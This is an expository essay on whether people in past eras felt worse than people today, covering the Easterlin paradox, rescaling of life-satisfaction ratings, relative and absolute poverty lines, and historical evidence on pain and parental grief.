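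O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, gives this as one explanation of why richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, while countries do not reliably become happier as they grow richer. O'Connor also notes that people's comparison groups change when they move, study or start a new job. A farmer's daughter who becomes a clerk in the city may be better off than anyone in her family has ever been, but she now works next to people who earn more.

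### Aspirations that follow income

From the early 1970s, Bernard van Praag and other economists at Leyden in the Netherlands studied expectations more directly by asking people what monthly income they would consider very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good or very good for their own family. The answers give an aspiration level, the income a person regards as satisfactory.

People with higher incomes named higher figures for a sufficient income, which van Praag called "preference drift". Later estimates often put the drift at about 60%, so if a family's income rises by 10%, the income it calls sufficient rises by about 6%. A family looking forward to a pay rise judges it by its current standards. Once the family is used to the money, more than half of the improvement it expected has gone, by its own reckoning. Aspirations therefore rise with income, but more slowly.

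In 2004, the economist Alois Stutzer found in Swiss survey data that higher aspirations make people less satisfied with life. Of two people with the same income, the one who thinks she needs more tends to be less satisfied, and higher aspirations reduced satisfaction about as much as higher income increased it. Aspirations were higher among people with higher incomes and among people in richer communities, so both of the baselines discussed so far seem to influence them.

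These are correlations, and the causation could also run in reverse. Ambitious people may earn more because they want more, and an unhappy person may decide that she needs more money. Prati and Senik add that such results fit either the treadmill or rescaling.

One study looked at people who had applied to a migration lottery in New Zealand. The winners had much higher incomes than the unsuccessful applicants and placed themselves higher than they had been before they moved, but they did not report greater well-being. The researchers attributed this contradiction to rescaling.

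### When bad cases become rare

The standards discussed so far are points on a scale, such as a sufficient income. People also use categories, as when they judge whether an act is cruel or an illness is serious, and the boundaries of these categories can move too.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students a thousand dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200, blue dots became rarer for some of the students. By the last 200, these students were calling dots blue that they would not have called blue at the start. The other students, who saw the same mix of colours throughout, did not change their judgements.

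Only 21 students took part, but the researchers found the same effect in further experiments. It persisted when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid people to keep their judgements consistent. The effect was the same whether the decline was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

The same thing happened with judgements that matter more. In one experiment, people looked at 800 computer-generated faces and said whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, they began to see milder ones as threatening. In another experiment, participants acted as an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

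Range-frequency theory may explain this, and Levari argued for that explanation in a later paper. Once most of the clearly blue dots have gone, a purplish dot ranks higher for blueness among those that remain. In the same way, a slap might rank low among the cruelties a child sees in a violent town, but near the top in a town where people rarely hit each other.

Other experiments have found the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for a target on a screen usually miss a higher proportion of targets when these are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Feedback seems to account for much of the difference. As targets became rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right tended to become more cautious, while people without feedback became more willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Moral judgements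 are more like the case without feedback, since nobody tells people after each one whether it was correct.

Even then, a wider category need not be a mistake. Levari and colleagues could measure the colour of each dot, but no one can measure where blue begins. Someone who rejects more of the ambiguous proposals at the end of the experiment may have become too strict, or may have been too lenient at the start. The researchers take no position on whether such changes are good, but they worry that people may fail to notice progress because they find new cases as fast as the old ones disappear.

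The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that psychologists had widened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He called this "concept creep" and distinguished between applying a word to new kinds of cases and applying it to milder ones. Researchers had first used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. They later applied the word to adults at work, and some no longer required the aggression to be repeated.

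Trauma is a particularly relevant example because the American Psychiatric Association's 1980 diagnostic manual described traumatic events as generally outside the range of usual human experience. By that standard, the death of a child might not have counted as traumatic in a village where most families had lost one, however much it hurt. Later editions dropped this condition. Haslam would count the change as a widening of the concept, but it also meant that the definition no longer depended on how common a misfortune was.

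Haslam's cases do not show that the concepts widened because the harms had become rarer. Campaigns, lawsuits and a better understanding of psychological injury could also have widened them. Not every such word has come to cover milder things, either. In 2023, Haslam and three colleagues examined the words used near "anxiety" and "depression" in decades of psychology abstracts and American texts. They expected the nearby words to have become less severe, but found that these had become more severe, perhaps because people increasingly wrote about anxiety and depression as illnesses.

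The experiments suggest caution about both modern judgements of the past and the judgements of people who lived then. A modern observer may call a childhood in 1750 abusive when the child's neighbours thought nothing of it, partly because the neighbours had seen many more childhoods that were worse.

### The linen shirt and the poverty line

Anyone who counts the poor has to state a standard, and economists have argued for centuries about whether it should rise as a country gets richer. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that in the Europe of his day a respectable labourer would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". He therefore counted the shirt as a necessity. He made the same point about leather shoes, which custom had made necessary for poor men and women in England, for men only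 in Scotland, and for neither in France.

Smith argued that what a person needs can depend on what other people have. Some modern statistics reflect this by counting people as poor if their income is below some fraction, often 60%, of their country's median. In "Poor, Relatively Speaking" (1983), the economist Amartya Sen objected to treating poverty as entirely relative. If a famine halved everyone's income, this kind of poverty line would also fall by half, and the number of people counted as poor would stay the same. And a person who could afford only one Cadillac a day would not be poor just because others could afford two.

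Sen also distrusted contentment as a measure, because deprived people may learn to want little. He proposed asking instead what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. One capability is appearing in public without shame, for which a Scottish labourer of 1776 needed a linen shirt, although a Roman had not. In Sen's modern example, most families own a television and teachers rely on it, so a child without one may be unable to follow the lessons. Being unable to take part in school is worse for her than simply owning less than her classmates. Poverty can therefore be an absolute lack of capabilities, even though the goods needed to avoid it are relative to the society.

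The sociologist Peter Townsend, who had defined poverty as lacking the resources to take part in the ordinary life of one's society, thought that Sen's account still conceded too much to the absolute view. In a reply published in 1985, he argued that society shapes people's needs as well as the goods that meet them. Even the amount of food a person needs depends on the work her society expects of her. He also feared that governments would hear "absolute" and pay the poor only enough to survive. Sen answered that an absolute need can change over time and need not concern food. It is absolute because a person can fail to meet it even if nobody else is doing better. This answers much of Townsend's objection, because heavier work does raise a person's need for food, but whether she has enough to eat doesn't depend on how much others have.

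The World Bank now uses both fixed poverty lines and one that rises with a country's living standards. Since June 2025, it has counted people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for the cost of living in each country. Its higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30 are typical of national poverty lines in lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. Its "societal" poverty line is half of what the median person in a country lives on, plus a little over a dollar a day, but never less than the extreme line. Where the median person lives on $40 a day, the societal line is more than $21.

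Even the extreme poverty line changes, because the World Bank bases it on the national lines of the poorest countries. When the Bank replaced the previous line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, much of the increase reflected higher national lines in those countries, beyond any rise in prices. The revision raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from about 713 million to 838 million, although it made nobody hungrier. A historian who wants to know whether hunger has fallen must therefore apply the same line to both dates.

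Sen's distinction also helps with lives in different eras. A woman without a telephone today may be unable to reach a doctor or find work. The village woman in 1750 could keep in touch with everyone she dealt with without one. Nor did she need a linen shirt if nobody in her village thought less of her for wearing wool. But she also could not get rid of her toothache, and the fact that her neighbours could not get rid of theirs either did not make up for that.

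## Have people become happier, or have they become stricter in their ratings?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have asked people in many countries to rate their own lives, often with the same question year after year. Living standards rose enormously over this period, so the answers should show whether people who live better also feel better. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin found that happiness reported in American surveys had fluctuated but hardly risen overall, although Americans had become much richer. Yet at any one time, rich people rate themselves happier than poor people do, and people in rich countries rate themselves happier than those in poor countries. Economists call this contradiction the Easterlin paradox.

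If ratings are a good measure of how people feel, life in a poorer era may have felt about as good as life today. But if people have since become stricter in their ratings, it may have felt much worse.

### How far ratings have risen with income

O'Connor defends the paradox and thinks many of its critics have tested a different claim. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it does move with income over a few years. The paradox concerns periods of at least ten years, preferably longer, so that a single boom or slump does not distort the result. To test it, researchers estimate how fast each country's income grew over the whole period and how much its average happiness rating changed per year. They then check whether ratings rose more in the countries where income grew faster.

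Easterlin and O'Connor ran this test in 2022 on two datasets covering up to 123 countries and found no meaningful relationship. Even on their largest estimate, a country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point would need about 100 years to gain one point of average happiness. That effect is slow but not negligible. After a century, the extra growth would have made the country more than two and a half times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and one point is about twice as much as the American average rose between 1959 and 2008.

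The relationship between growth and satisfaction was even weaker in the 71 less-developed countries than in the developed ones, though one might expect growth to matter more where people are poor. Nigerians became less satisfied on average between 1990 and 2012 while their economy grew quickly, and satisfaction in India stagnated.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers rejected the paradox in 2008, arguing that people do become more satisfied as their country grows richer. In their view, post-war Japan had looked like an exception only because the question in the Japanese survey kept changing. Veenhoven has argued for decades that economic growth and happiness go together in most countries. O'Connor replies that nearly every economy grows in the long run, so Veenhoven's claim means only that happiness has risen in most countries. Testing whether growth was the reason requires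 comparing countries that grew fast with countries that grew slowly.

This is a fair reply, but the comparison has weaknesses too. Each country supplies only one long-run trend, however often researchers repeat a survey, and a test on noisy trends can easily miss a modest effect. The result also depends on which countries researchers include. Easterlin and O'Connor treated thirteen formerly communist countries separately, because the surveys there began only after communism collapsed, when income and happiness were both recovering from a deep fall. Researchers who included these countries would mistake a recovery for long-run growth, but leaving them out removes some of the clearest cases in which income and happiness both rose.

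Both sides accept that ratings can rise. In most of the countries that Easterlin and O'Connor studied, people became more satisfied over long periods. Easterlin credited full employment and social safety nets. O'Connor gives a similar explanation for why rich countries are happier than poor ones at any given time. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to protect workers and support the unemployed, so happiness may have spread in the same geographical pattern as wealth without depending on wealth.

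A flat trend in reported happiness could also be accurate. Growth can bring congestion, pollution and a loss of trust between people, and these may cancel much of what higher incomes add. People would then feel about the same as before, and we would not need to suppose that their standards had changed.

### A changed feeling or a changed rating

Still, standards probably have moved, and Prati and Senik set out two ways in which this could keep ratings flat. Let *c* stand for a person's circumstances, such as her income, and *a* for her aspirations. Let *h* be how satisfied she actually feels and *f* the way she turns this feeling into a number. If she is on the hedonic treadmill, then

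rating = f(h(c, a))

Her aspirations are part of what produces the feeling, so when they rise, the same income satisfies her less. If she has rescaled instead, then

rating = f(h(c), a)

Here her feeling depends only on her circumstances, and her aspirations affect only the number she gives it.

Ratings cannot distinguish the treadmill from rescaling. Suppose that people's circumstances and aspirations both rise by four points between two surveys. On the treadmill, people feel the gap between their circumstances and their aspirations and report it accurately, so they feel no happier and their rating stays the same. Under rescaling, they feel four points happier, but their rating still doesn't change because they subtract their aspirations when they choose a number.

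| | Circumstances | Aspirations | Feeling on the treadmill | Feeling under rescaling | Rating in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | 20 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Later survey | 24 | 17 | 7 | 24 | 7 |

The ratings are the same, although people feel no better in one case and clearly better in the other.

Remembered ratings also cannot show which explanation is right, unless one already knows what people are remembering. People asked how happy they were some years ago usually say they were less happy than now, even though the ratings from that time were just as high. Easterlin thought that they recall their old income rather than the old feeling, and judge that income by what they want today. On the rescaling view, they recall the feeling correctly but place it on today's stricter scale. In the example, both accounts predict that people at the later survey will give their earlier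 lives a three (20 minus 17).

Prati and Senik call the two explanations observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same answers, and think that both processes probably occur. They work out what would follow if rescaling were the whole explanation.

Economists have more often assumed the treadmill. But Angus Deaton pointed out in 2008 that the top of the ladder will move up as living standards rise. In 2009, Kahneman concluded that people do not adapt to their country's prosperity, although he had expected the opposite.

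### Correcting the ratings with people's memories

In 1959, Hadley Cantril, the psychologist who devised the ladder question, asked a sample of Americans where they stood on the ladder and where they had stood five years earlier. The polling company Gallup kept asking both questions, with some gaps, until 2008. Prati and Senik found the old surveys in an archive and combined them with newer ones, for a total of nineteen surveys over half a century.

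In 1959, Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they said they had stood at 5.92 five years earlier. Part of this gap could come from poor memory. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart, assuming that hardly anyone's idea of the best possible life would change in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier rating as 0.12 points lower than it had been.

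On the rescaling view, people in 1964 would have given only 6.04 (5.92 + 0.12) to the satisfaction they rated 6.58 in 1959. Converting the 1964 rating of 6.81 to the 1959 ladder also requires an assumption about how the ladder changed.

- **Only the top moved.** The worst possible life stays where it was and the best improves, so every step grows in the same proportion, 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.09. The corrected figure for 1964 is 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.42.
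- **The whole ladder moved.** Both ends rise by the same amount, 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54, and the steps keep their size. The corrected figure is 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35.

The average rating rose by only 0.23 points between the two surveys, but latent satisfaction would have risen by 0.84 or 0.77. In the 2026 discussion paper, the formula for the case in which the whole ladder moves has a plus sign before the memory term. The figures in the paper's tables follow only from a minus sign, which Prati and Senik had also used in slides from October 2024.

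They grouped the surveys into ten five-year periods and repeated this step from each period to the next, building on the previous result. The table shows values for some of the periods, in points on the 1959 ladder.

| Period | Average rating | Corrected, only the top moved | Corrected, the whole ladder moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–68 | 6.81 | 7.43 | 7.36 |
| 1984–88 | 6.50 | 11.68 | 10.15 |
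| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 17.21 | 12.68 |

Latent satisfaction roughly doubled from its 1959 level if the whole ladder moved, and rose to about two and a half times that level if only the top moved. Income per head almost tripled over the same years. Even the small rise in the uncorrected ratings is doubtful, because they jumped when the survey source changed and showed no clear trend between those changes.

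Taken literally, the corrected figures are hard to believe. An average of 17.2 would mean that the typical American of 2008 was far more satisfied than anyone at the top of the ladder in 1959. If the whole ladder moved, its bottom rose by 5.57 points, so the worst life Americans could imagine in 2008 would have been nearly as satisfying as the average American life of 1959. Prati and Senik concede that a shift without stretching may not be plausible, and they advise against concluding that American happiness more than doubled. They think it equally wrong to conclude from the flat ratings that happiness did not rise.

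### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The correction can also make the present look worse. Germans rated their lives slightly higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2019. But in 2022, when members of a German panel rated how satisfied they had been in each of the past few years, they put 2019 at 7.17 and 2020 at only 6.58. After the correction, latent satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points in 2020. Prati and Senik suggest that people rated their lives higher even though their lives had become worse, because the best life they thought possible had shrunk during the pandemic.

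The French results for 2020 are similar, but the result for 2021 is odd. In 2021, people rated the previous year at 5.96 on average, although the average rating in 2020 had been 6.72. The method treats this gap as rescaling, so it estimates latent satisfaction in 2021 at about 7.1, well above its estimate of 6.7 for the year before the pandemic. It's hard to see why the French would have felt so much better in 2021, when the pandemic was not over. They may have remembered the first lockdowns as worse than they had felt at the time.

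Ukraine's average rating barely changed between 2018 (4.66) and 2023 (4.67), a year after Russia's full-scale invasion. But Ukrainians in 2023 recalled their 2018 satisfaction as 6.56. When Prati and Senik correct for the gap between the recalled and original ratings, their estimate of latent satisfaction in 2023 falls to 3.26 or 2.66, depending on how people's use of the scale changed.

Few people would doubt that the war made Ukrainians' lives worse, so this is the most convincing case of a rating that hides a change. The size of the fall is less certain. Prati and Senik used their American estimate of the memory error, although they advise against using it outside Western countries. In South African data, the same error, measured over two weeks, was 0.4 to 0.5 points. Even an error of that size would explain only part of the gap of almost two points. However, people who have lost a home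 or a relative may also remember peacetime as better than it felt at the time, and surveys two weeks apart cannot detect that.

### How much depends on the memory error

When the whole ladder moves, the calculation is a simple sum. It starts with the 1959 rating and adds, for each later period, the improvement people reported over the previous five years, minus 0.12 to adjust for memory. Americans reported moving up in every survey, by about three quarters of a point on average. Over nine periods these gains add up to a large rise, but any error repeated in each period would also accumulate.

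If people's memory error over five years were 0.74 points, the correction would disappear, and the 2004–08 figure would be 7.1, the same as the uncorrected rating. With an error of 0.60, the largest that Prati and Senik tried, the 2004–08 figure would be about 8.4. As they stress, latent satisfaction still rises in that case, but most of the rise is gone.

So it matters a great deal whether the average error measured over two weeks is the same over five years. Prati and Senik assume that it is. They argue that in studies of memory, recollections become less accurate with time but show no sign of drifting further in one direction. They also tested memory of income, which has a correct answer. They asked 557 people in Britain what they had earned one year and two years earlier, and compared the replies with what the same people had reported at the time. The average error was the same for both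 intervals.

That is useful evidence, but a person can work out an old salary from a payslip or the job she had then, and she has no similar way to check an old feeling. In an earlier paper, the same economists, Prati and Senik (2022), found that happy people remember more improvement in their lives than there was, while unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have got worse. Most Americans place themselves in the upper half of the ladder, so on average they may well remember too much improvement. It is unknown whether this bias is larger over five years than over two weeks.

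An error in one survey also carries through to the end of the series. For 1998, the discussion paper lists a current rating of 7.10 and a remembered rating of 5.70, but gives the difference as 0.40 instead of 1.40. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. If 0.40 is correct, then assuming the whole ladder moves, the figure for 2004–08 falls from 12.7 to 11.7.

Each survey also sampled different people, but Prati and Senik treat the country as if it were one person. This could mislead even if everyone remembered the past perfectly. Suppose that in every generation life gets better between the ages of twenty and forty. People in that age range would truthfully report an improvement at each survey, and adding up their reports would show national progress. But the country need not have become any happier, because new twenty-year-olds keep taking their place. If life tends to get worse at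 some other age, reports from people of that age would cause the opposite error. Surveying the same people for decades and asking them about the past each time would avoid this problem, but Prati and Senik know of no such survey longer than four years.

### Do the corrected ratings measure anything better?

Prati and Senik checked their method on shorter surveys that did follow the same people. In the German panel of the 1980s, life events such as marriage and unemployment explained about 1% of the year-to-year changes in ordinary ratings and 1.5 to 2 times that share in corrected ratings. After a child's birth, ordinary ratings fell but corrected ratings rose. Prati and Senik think parents feel better but have raised their idea of the best possible life. This result is fragile, because the effect of a birth was no longer clearly different from zero when they doubled the memory error to 0.24.

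Interviewers for a British panel asked people directly whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago. The answers correlated more strongly with changes in corrected ratings (0.53 to 0.60) than with changes in ordinary ratings (0.34). But people answered this question and the one about last year's satisfaction in the same interview. Someone who believes her life has improved will probably say so both times, whether or not she is right about how she felt a year ago.

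Testing the ratings against later behaviour avoids this problem. In the German panel, changes in corrected ratings predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in ordinary ratings did. They did no better at predicting who would leave unemployment. As a check, Prati and Senik tried to predict which tenants would have to move because their landlord ended the lease, and neither kind of rating could do that. So remembered ratings contain information that ordinary ratings lack. But a couple may decide to have a child because they believe their life is improving, and the prediction would work just as well if that belief came from judging the past by today's aspirations.

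Americans in the January 2024 survey also answered questions about their own standards. 42% said that their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 38% said that it was the same and 20% said that it was lower. Half said that their idea of the worst possible life had not changed. This suggests that the ends of the ladder do change for many people. But the question included the example of someone whose idea of a perfect income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000, and after several years of inflation some respondents may have been thinking only of higher prices.

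Prati and Senik treat their two cases as limits, with the truth somewhere between them. In good times, this holds only if the bottom of the ladder does not fall. But the most common change people described was a higher top and a lower bottom. If the ladder had changed like that since 1959, and people remembered their feelings correctly, latent satisfaction would have risen by even more than the larger estimate.

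### Measuring the same event in different decades

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for rescaling without relying on memory. If each step of the scale now covers a larger difference in happiness, an event that hurts as much as ever should lower people's ratings by fewer steps than it used to.

He used about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022. For each five-year period, he estimated how much people's satisfaction changed in the year they found a partner, moved in together, separated, lost a spouse or became unemployed. On average, the effect shrank by about 35% over the three decades. Suppose losing a job once lowered satisfaction by one point and now lowers it by 0.65. If it still hurts just as much, each point must now represent 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, times as much feeling. This is roughly how he arrives at his estimate that latent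 happiness may be up to 50% higher than the ratings suggest.

This approach has an advantage over remembered ratings, because a simple treadmill would not produce the shrinking. In the invented example above, a loss that lowers circumstances by three points lowers the feeling by three points in both surveys, however high aspirations have risen. But the method can detect only stretching. If both ends of the scale had moved up together, every event would still change ratings by the same number of points, and Harrison would have found no shrinking.

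He has to assume that the events hurt as much in 2022 as in 1991, which nobody can observe. He allowed for two ways this could be false. Older people may take such events more calmly, and an event may hurt less when it is common, since someone who loses a job has less reason to feel ashamed if many neighbours are out of work too. But separation may also have become easier as more women earned their own money, and the comparison starts just after German reunification, when losing a job in the former East may have been unusually frightening.

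A change in the scale would explain why the effects of such different events all shrank, but so would rising wealth. A family with savings copes better with a job loss and can more easily afford two homes after a separation. If wealth is why the effects shrank, people are better protected than they were and have not become stricter in their ratings.

Harrison mentions an older argument against rescaling, from Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger. They compared how strongly people's circumstances influence their life evaluations and their reported feelings. They reasoned that a shift in aspirations should distort only the evaluations, since a report of having felt tense or cheerful does not refer to a best possible life. The effects were of similar size, so they saw little evidence of rescaling. However, they compared different people at one time, so their result does not rule out a slow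 change in standards that everyone shares.

### What a single correction may miss

All these methods assume that an old scale and a new one differ only in position or length. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, describes a deeper problem he calls scale norming, in which people use qualitatively different scales to answer the same question at different times. Suppose that in 1959 a man put a steady job and a house of his own at the top of the ladder, and that in 2008 his daughter puts interesting work and an equal marriage there. Her standard isn't simply higher or lower than his, so shifting or stretching her scale won't convert her rating into his. The births in the German panel may be an example, because a new child can change what people want from life as well as how much they want.

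Fabian concludes that scale norming makes ratings hard to compare, both between people and over time, but how serious this is depends on the comparison. In 2022, the economist Caspar Kaiser used people's memories more cautiously than Prati and Senik, relying only on whether people said they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year before. According to Harrison, most of the estimated effects of circumstances on satisfaction stayed the same size after Kaiser's correction. Ratings may therefore show fairly well whether unemployment is worse than divorce, even if they are a poor guide to whether people were happier in 1959.

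Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur have also studied whether people treat the steps of a scale as equal, so that moving from three to four means as much as moving from seven to eight. Equal steps would justify some of the arithmetic in this research, such as taking averages. But a ladder's steps could be equal in both 1959 and 2008 and still be longer in 2008, just as two rulers can each have evenly spaced marks but different units. Evidence that people use a scale evenly therefore does not show that its meaning has stayed the same for fifty years.

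Prati and Senik do not estimate how much rescaling and the treadmill each contribute. Uncorrected ratings show how people felt only if nobody rescales, and corrected ratings only if nobody adapts. They consider both assumptions too extreme and expect the truth to lie in between. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that people's feelings can change without their ratings showing it. But people who become disabled or stay poor recover incompletely, and adaptation is only partial in other cases, which suggests that not all adaptation is rescaling. The American ratings are therefore compatible with either a modest or a large rise in latent satisfaction since 1959.

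The uncertainty grows quickly over longer periods. Even if someone had asked the villagers a ladder question every five years from 1750 to 2008, an error of only 0.1 points in the same direction at each of the roughly fifty-two steps would add up to more than five points, or half the ladder.

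## Did people in the past suffer less from hardships they were used to?

Nobody asked villagers in 1750 to rate their lives, so the evidence about how their hardships felt is indirect. Some of it comes from diaries and medical records, and some from living people who have experienced great pain or poverty.

### Pain and the scale people rate it on

Hospitals often ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 10 means something like the worst pain imaginable. What a person can imagine depends partly on what she has been through. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* reports a lecture on this problem by the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk. A woman who has just given birth calls the pain "very strong", and later that day she calls a cup of tea "very strong" too. She is comparing the labour with other pains and the tea with other teas. Bartoshuk argued that childbirth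 stretches a woman's pain scale, so when she rates a pain 4, she is probably in more pain than a man who gives the same rating but has never felt anything as bad as childbirth.

A village woman who had been through seven labours without pain relief might have rated her toothache a three where a modern patient in equal pain would rate it a six. Bartoshuk, Fast and Snyder (2005) point out in *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* that comparing two groups' ratings is invalid if the labels stand for different intensities in each group.

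Bartoshuk's remedy is magnitude matching, in which people match the strength of one sensation to that of an unrelated kind. She tried it on "supertasters", who are born with more of the structures that hold taste buds. They and ordinary tasters rated a cola about equally sweet, slightly above the middle of the scale. But when she asked them to adjust a tone until it was as loud as the drink was sweet, ordinary tasters stopped at 80 decibels and supertasters at 90. Adding ten decibels makes a tone sound about twice as loud, so if both groups hear alike, the cola tasted roughly twice as sweet to the supertasters.

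Researchers can match pain to the brightness of a light, or use a general scale, whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes a study in which 80 pain-clinic patients used both the general scale and an ordinary one. For the same pain, they averaged 6.13 out of 10 on the ordinary scale and 4.35 on the general one.

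The wording at the top of a pain scale may matter less than this suggests. *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain* reports a randomised trial in which 829 Americans with chronic pain used a scale where ten had one of the two labels in the title. The two groups' scores were similar. But random assignment should have given the groups similar histories of pain, so the trial could not show whether a harder history changes what a label means. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*, Bartoshuk herself thinks it unlikely that anyone will find a truly common standard.

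Magnitude matching is also impossible with the dead. The nearest substitute is to look at what they were willing to go through to end a pain. The diarist Samuel Pepys had suffered from a bladder stone since his youth. In 1658 he let a surgeon cut it out without anaesthetic, in an operation that killed many patients, and he later celebrated its anniversary. The stone evidently still hurt enough for him to risk his life, even though he had had years to get used to it. People who let a barber pull a tooth made a similar choice on a smaller scale. We can't infer how much people suffered on average from these choices, though, because those whose pain had become bearable would not have sought treatment.

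### Doctors who thought that other people felt less

In the 1930s, the French surgeon René Leriche argued that earlier generations really felt less pain. *Pain Sensitivity* (Bourke 2014), a history of beliefs about who feels pain, describes one of his examples. A brave young man would not let anyone cut his elbow without an anaesthetic, although his grandfather had refused one for the same operation after being wounded in 1870. Leriche believed that people without pain relief had become hardened and "came to feel it less". He thought aspirin had made his contemporaries notice small pains, and that noticing them made them worse.

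Attention affects pain, so Leriche could be partly right. But his example does not support him, because the grandfather refused the anaesthetic for fear that the surgeons would amputate his arm while he was unconscious. He might have felt every cut and still thought the pain worth enduring to keep the arm.

Doctors have often been wrong about who feels less. Ether came into use in surgery in 1846, but it carried risks. *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery* (Pernick, 1983) explains that American doctors came to weigh those risks against the suffering an anaesthetic would spare the patient, which meant guessing how much each patient would suffer. According to Coulehan's (1998) summary of Pernick's book *A Calculus of Suffering*, they assumed that women felt more pain than men, the rich more than the poor, the young more than the old, and white people more than Black people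 and Native Americans. Records from Massachusetts General Hospital and elsewhere show that surgeons acted on these beliefs when they decided who would get an anaesthetic. Hektoen International notes that newborn babies went without anaesthetics for another century.

Patients could not have corrected the ranking by behaving differently. Bourke found that doctors took a labourer's or an immigrant's silence as proof of dull nerves and his cries as proof of a weak character, but admired an educated man's self-control when he kept quiet.

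One of these beliefs was eventually tested. William Mengert, an American obstetrician, had been taught as a student that Black babies had softer heads and so needed less help to be born. He and his colleagues in Dallas then began leaving every woman in labour alone until it was clear that she could not give birth unaided. White women turned out to manage without help too. Doctors had been intervening sooner with white women, and had mistaken the effect of this habit for a physical difference.

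A historian who assumes that villagers were used to pain risks the same mistake, since the villagers cannot object and their composure seems to confirm the assumption. According to *Pain and Surgery in England, circa 1620–circa 1740*, their own surgeons paid close attention to pain, both as a clue to what was wrong and as something to treat. The image of the callous surgeon before ether is partly a later invention. *When Surgery Really Hurt* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) traces it to surgeons of the later nineteenth century who wanted to look modern by comparison.

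Still, the same injury can hurt some people much less than others. During the Second World War, the American doctor Henry Beecher questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers. A third said they felt no pain, and another quarter said they felt only a little. These men could still feel other pain, because they protested as loudly as anyone at a clumsy injection. Beecher thought this was because a wound took a soldier out of danger and into a hospital, whereas a civilian's accident was the start of his troubles.

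Beecher's soldiers were not used to being wounded. The meaning of their pain seems to have mattered more than its familiarity, and meaning could make pain in the past either milder or worse. Morse and Park (1988), in *Home Birth and Hospital Deliveries*, asked parents to compare childbirth with eight other painful events. Parents who had chosen a hospital birth rated childbirth as more painful than those who had chosen a home birth. Women who feared the pain may have been more likely to choose a hospital, so the setting may not have caused the difference. Women in 1750 gave birth at home, in familiar surroundings, but they also knew neighbours who had died in labour, and fear of dying could well have made the pain worse.

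### Parents who expected to lose children

The French historian Philippe Ariès argued in *Centuries of Childhood* (1960) that parents in earlier centuries could not let themselves become too attached to children who would probably die. He cited the essayist Montaigne, who wrote that he had lost two or three children in infancy, with regret but without great sorrow. In 1977, Lawrence Stone made a similar argument about England.

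If Ariès was right, frequent deaths caused less grief than we would expect because parents protected themselves by loving their children less, which would also have reduced the joy they took in them. Montaigne's testimony is doubtful support for this, however, because his children had died while living with wet nurses, and he may hardly have known them. His word *fâcherie*, which Ariès's translator renders as "sorrow", can also mean vexation, and he may only have been claiming that he did not complain.

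Linda Pollock tested the theory in *Forgotten Children* (1983) by reading hundreds of British and American diaries and autobiographies from 1500 to 1900. She found no sign that parents' grief deepened over those four centuries. Parents in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worried when a child fell ill and were often distraught when it died.

The diary of Ralph Josselin, an Essex clergyman, suggests that a parent's grief depended partly on the child's age. When his ten-day-old son died in 1648, he wrote that the family's affections were "not so wonted unto it", meaning not yet attached to the baby. Two years later his eight-year-old daughter Mary died, and he remembered her as "a bundle of sweetness". He faced the same risk of losing a child both times, so that risk had not made him indifferent. Ariès may have been partly right about newborn babies, but his explanation does not fit Josselin's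 grief for Mary.

Nehemiah Wallington, a London craftsman, lost a small daughter to the plague in 1625. His wife urged him to accept the death, and he believed, as the sermons of the time advised, that he should submit to God's will. But he wrote that he could not be comforted, and he feared that so much grief offended God. A historian who had only the sermons might conclude that parents did submit.

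Diaries are a biased sample because the people who kept them could write and were often unusually devout, and because parents who felt little grief had little reason to write about it. The notes of Richard Napier, a clergyman who treated the sick in Buckinghamshire in the early seventeenth century, include poorer people. The historian Michael MacDonald studied them in *Mystical Bedlam* (1981) and found that many of the patients deeply troubled by a child's death were mothers. These mothers were not typical either, because they had sought help, but living where child deaths were common had not protected them from distress.

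Parents who show no grief are harder to interpret. In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described a shanty town in north-eastern Brazil where many babies died and their mothers often did not cry. She concluded that poverty and repeated loss had taught the women to hold back their love until a child seemed likely to live. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in that part of Brazil, had offered another explanation in 1988. Women there believed that a mother's tears would wet the wings of her dead child and keep it from flying to heaven. A woman who believed this had a reason not to cry however much she grieved. A lack of tears is consistent with either explanation, whether in Brazil or in a village in 1750.

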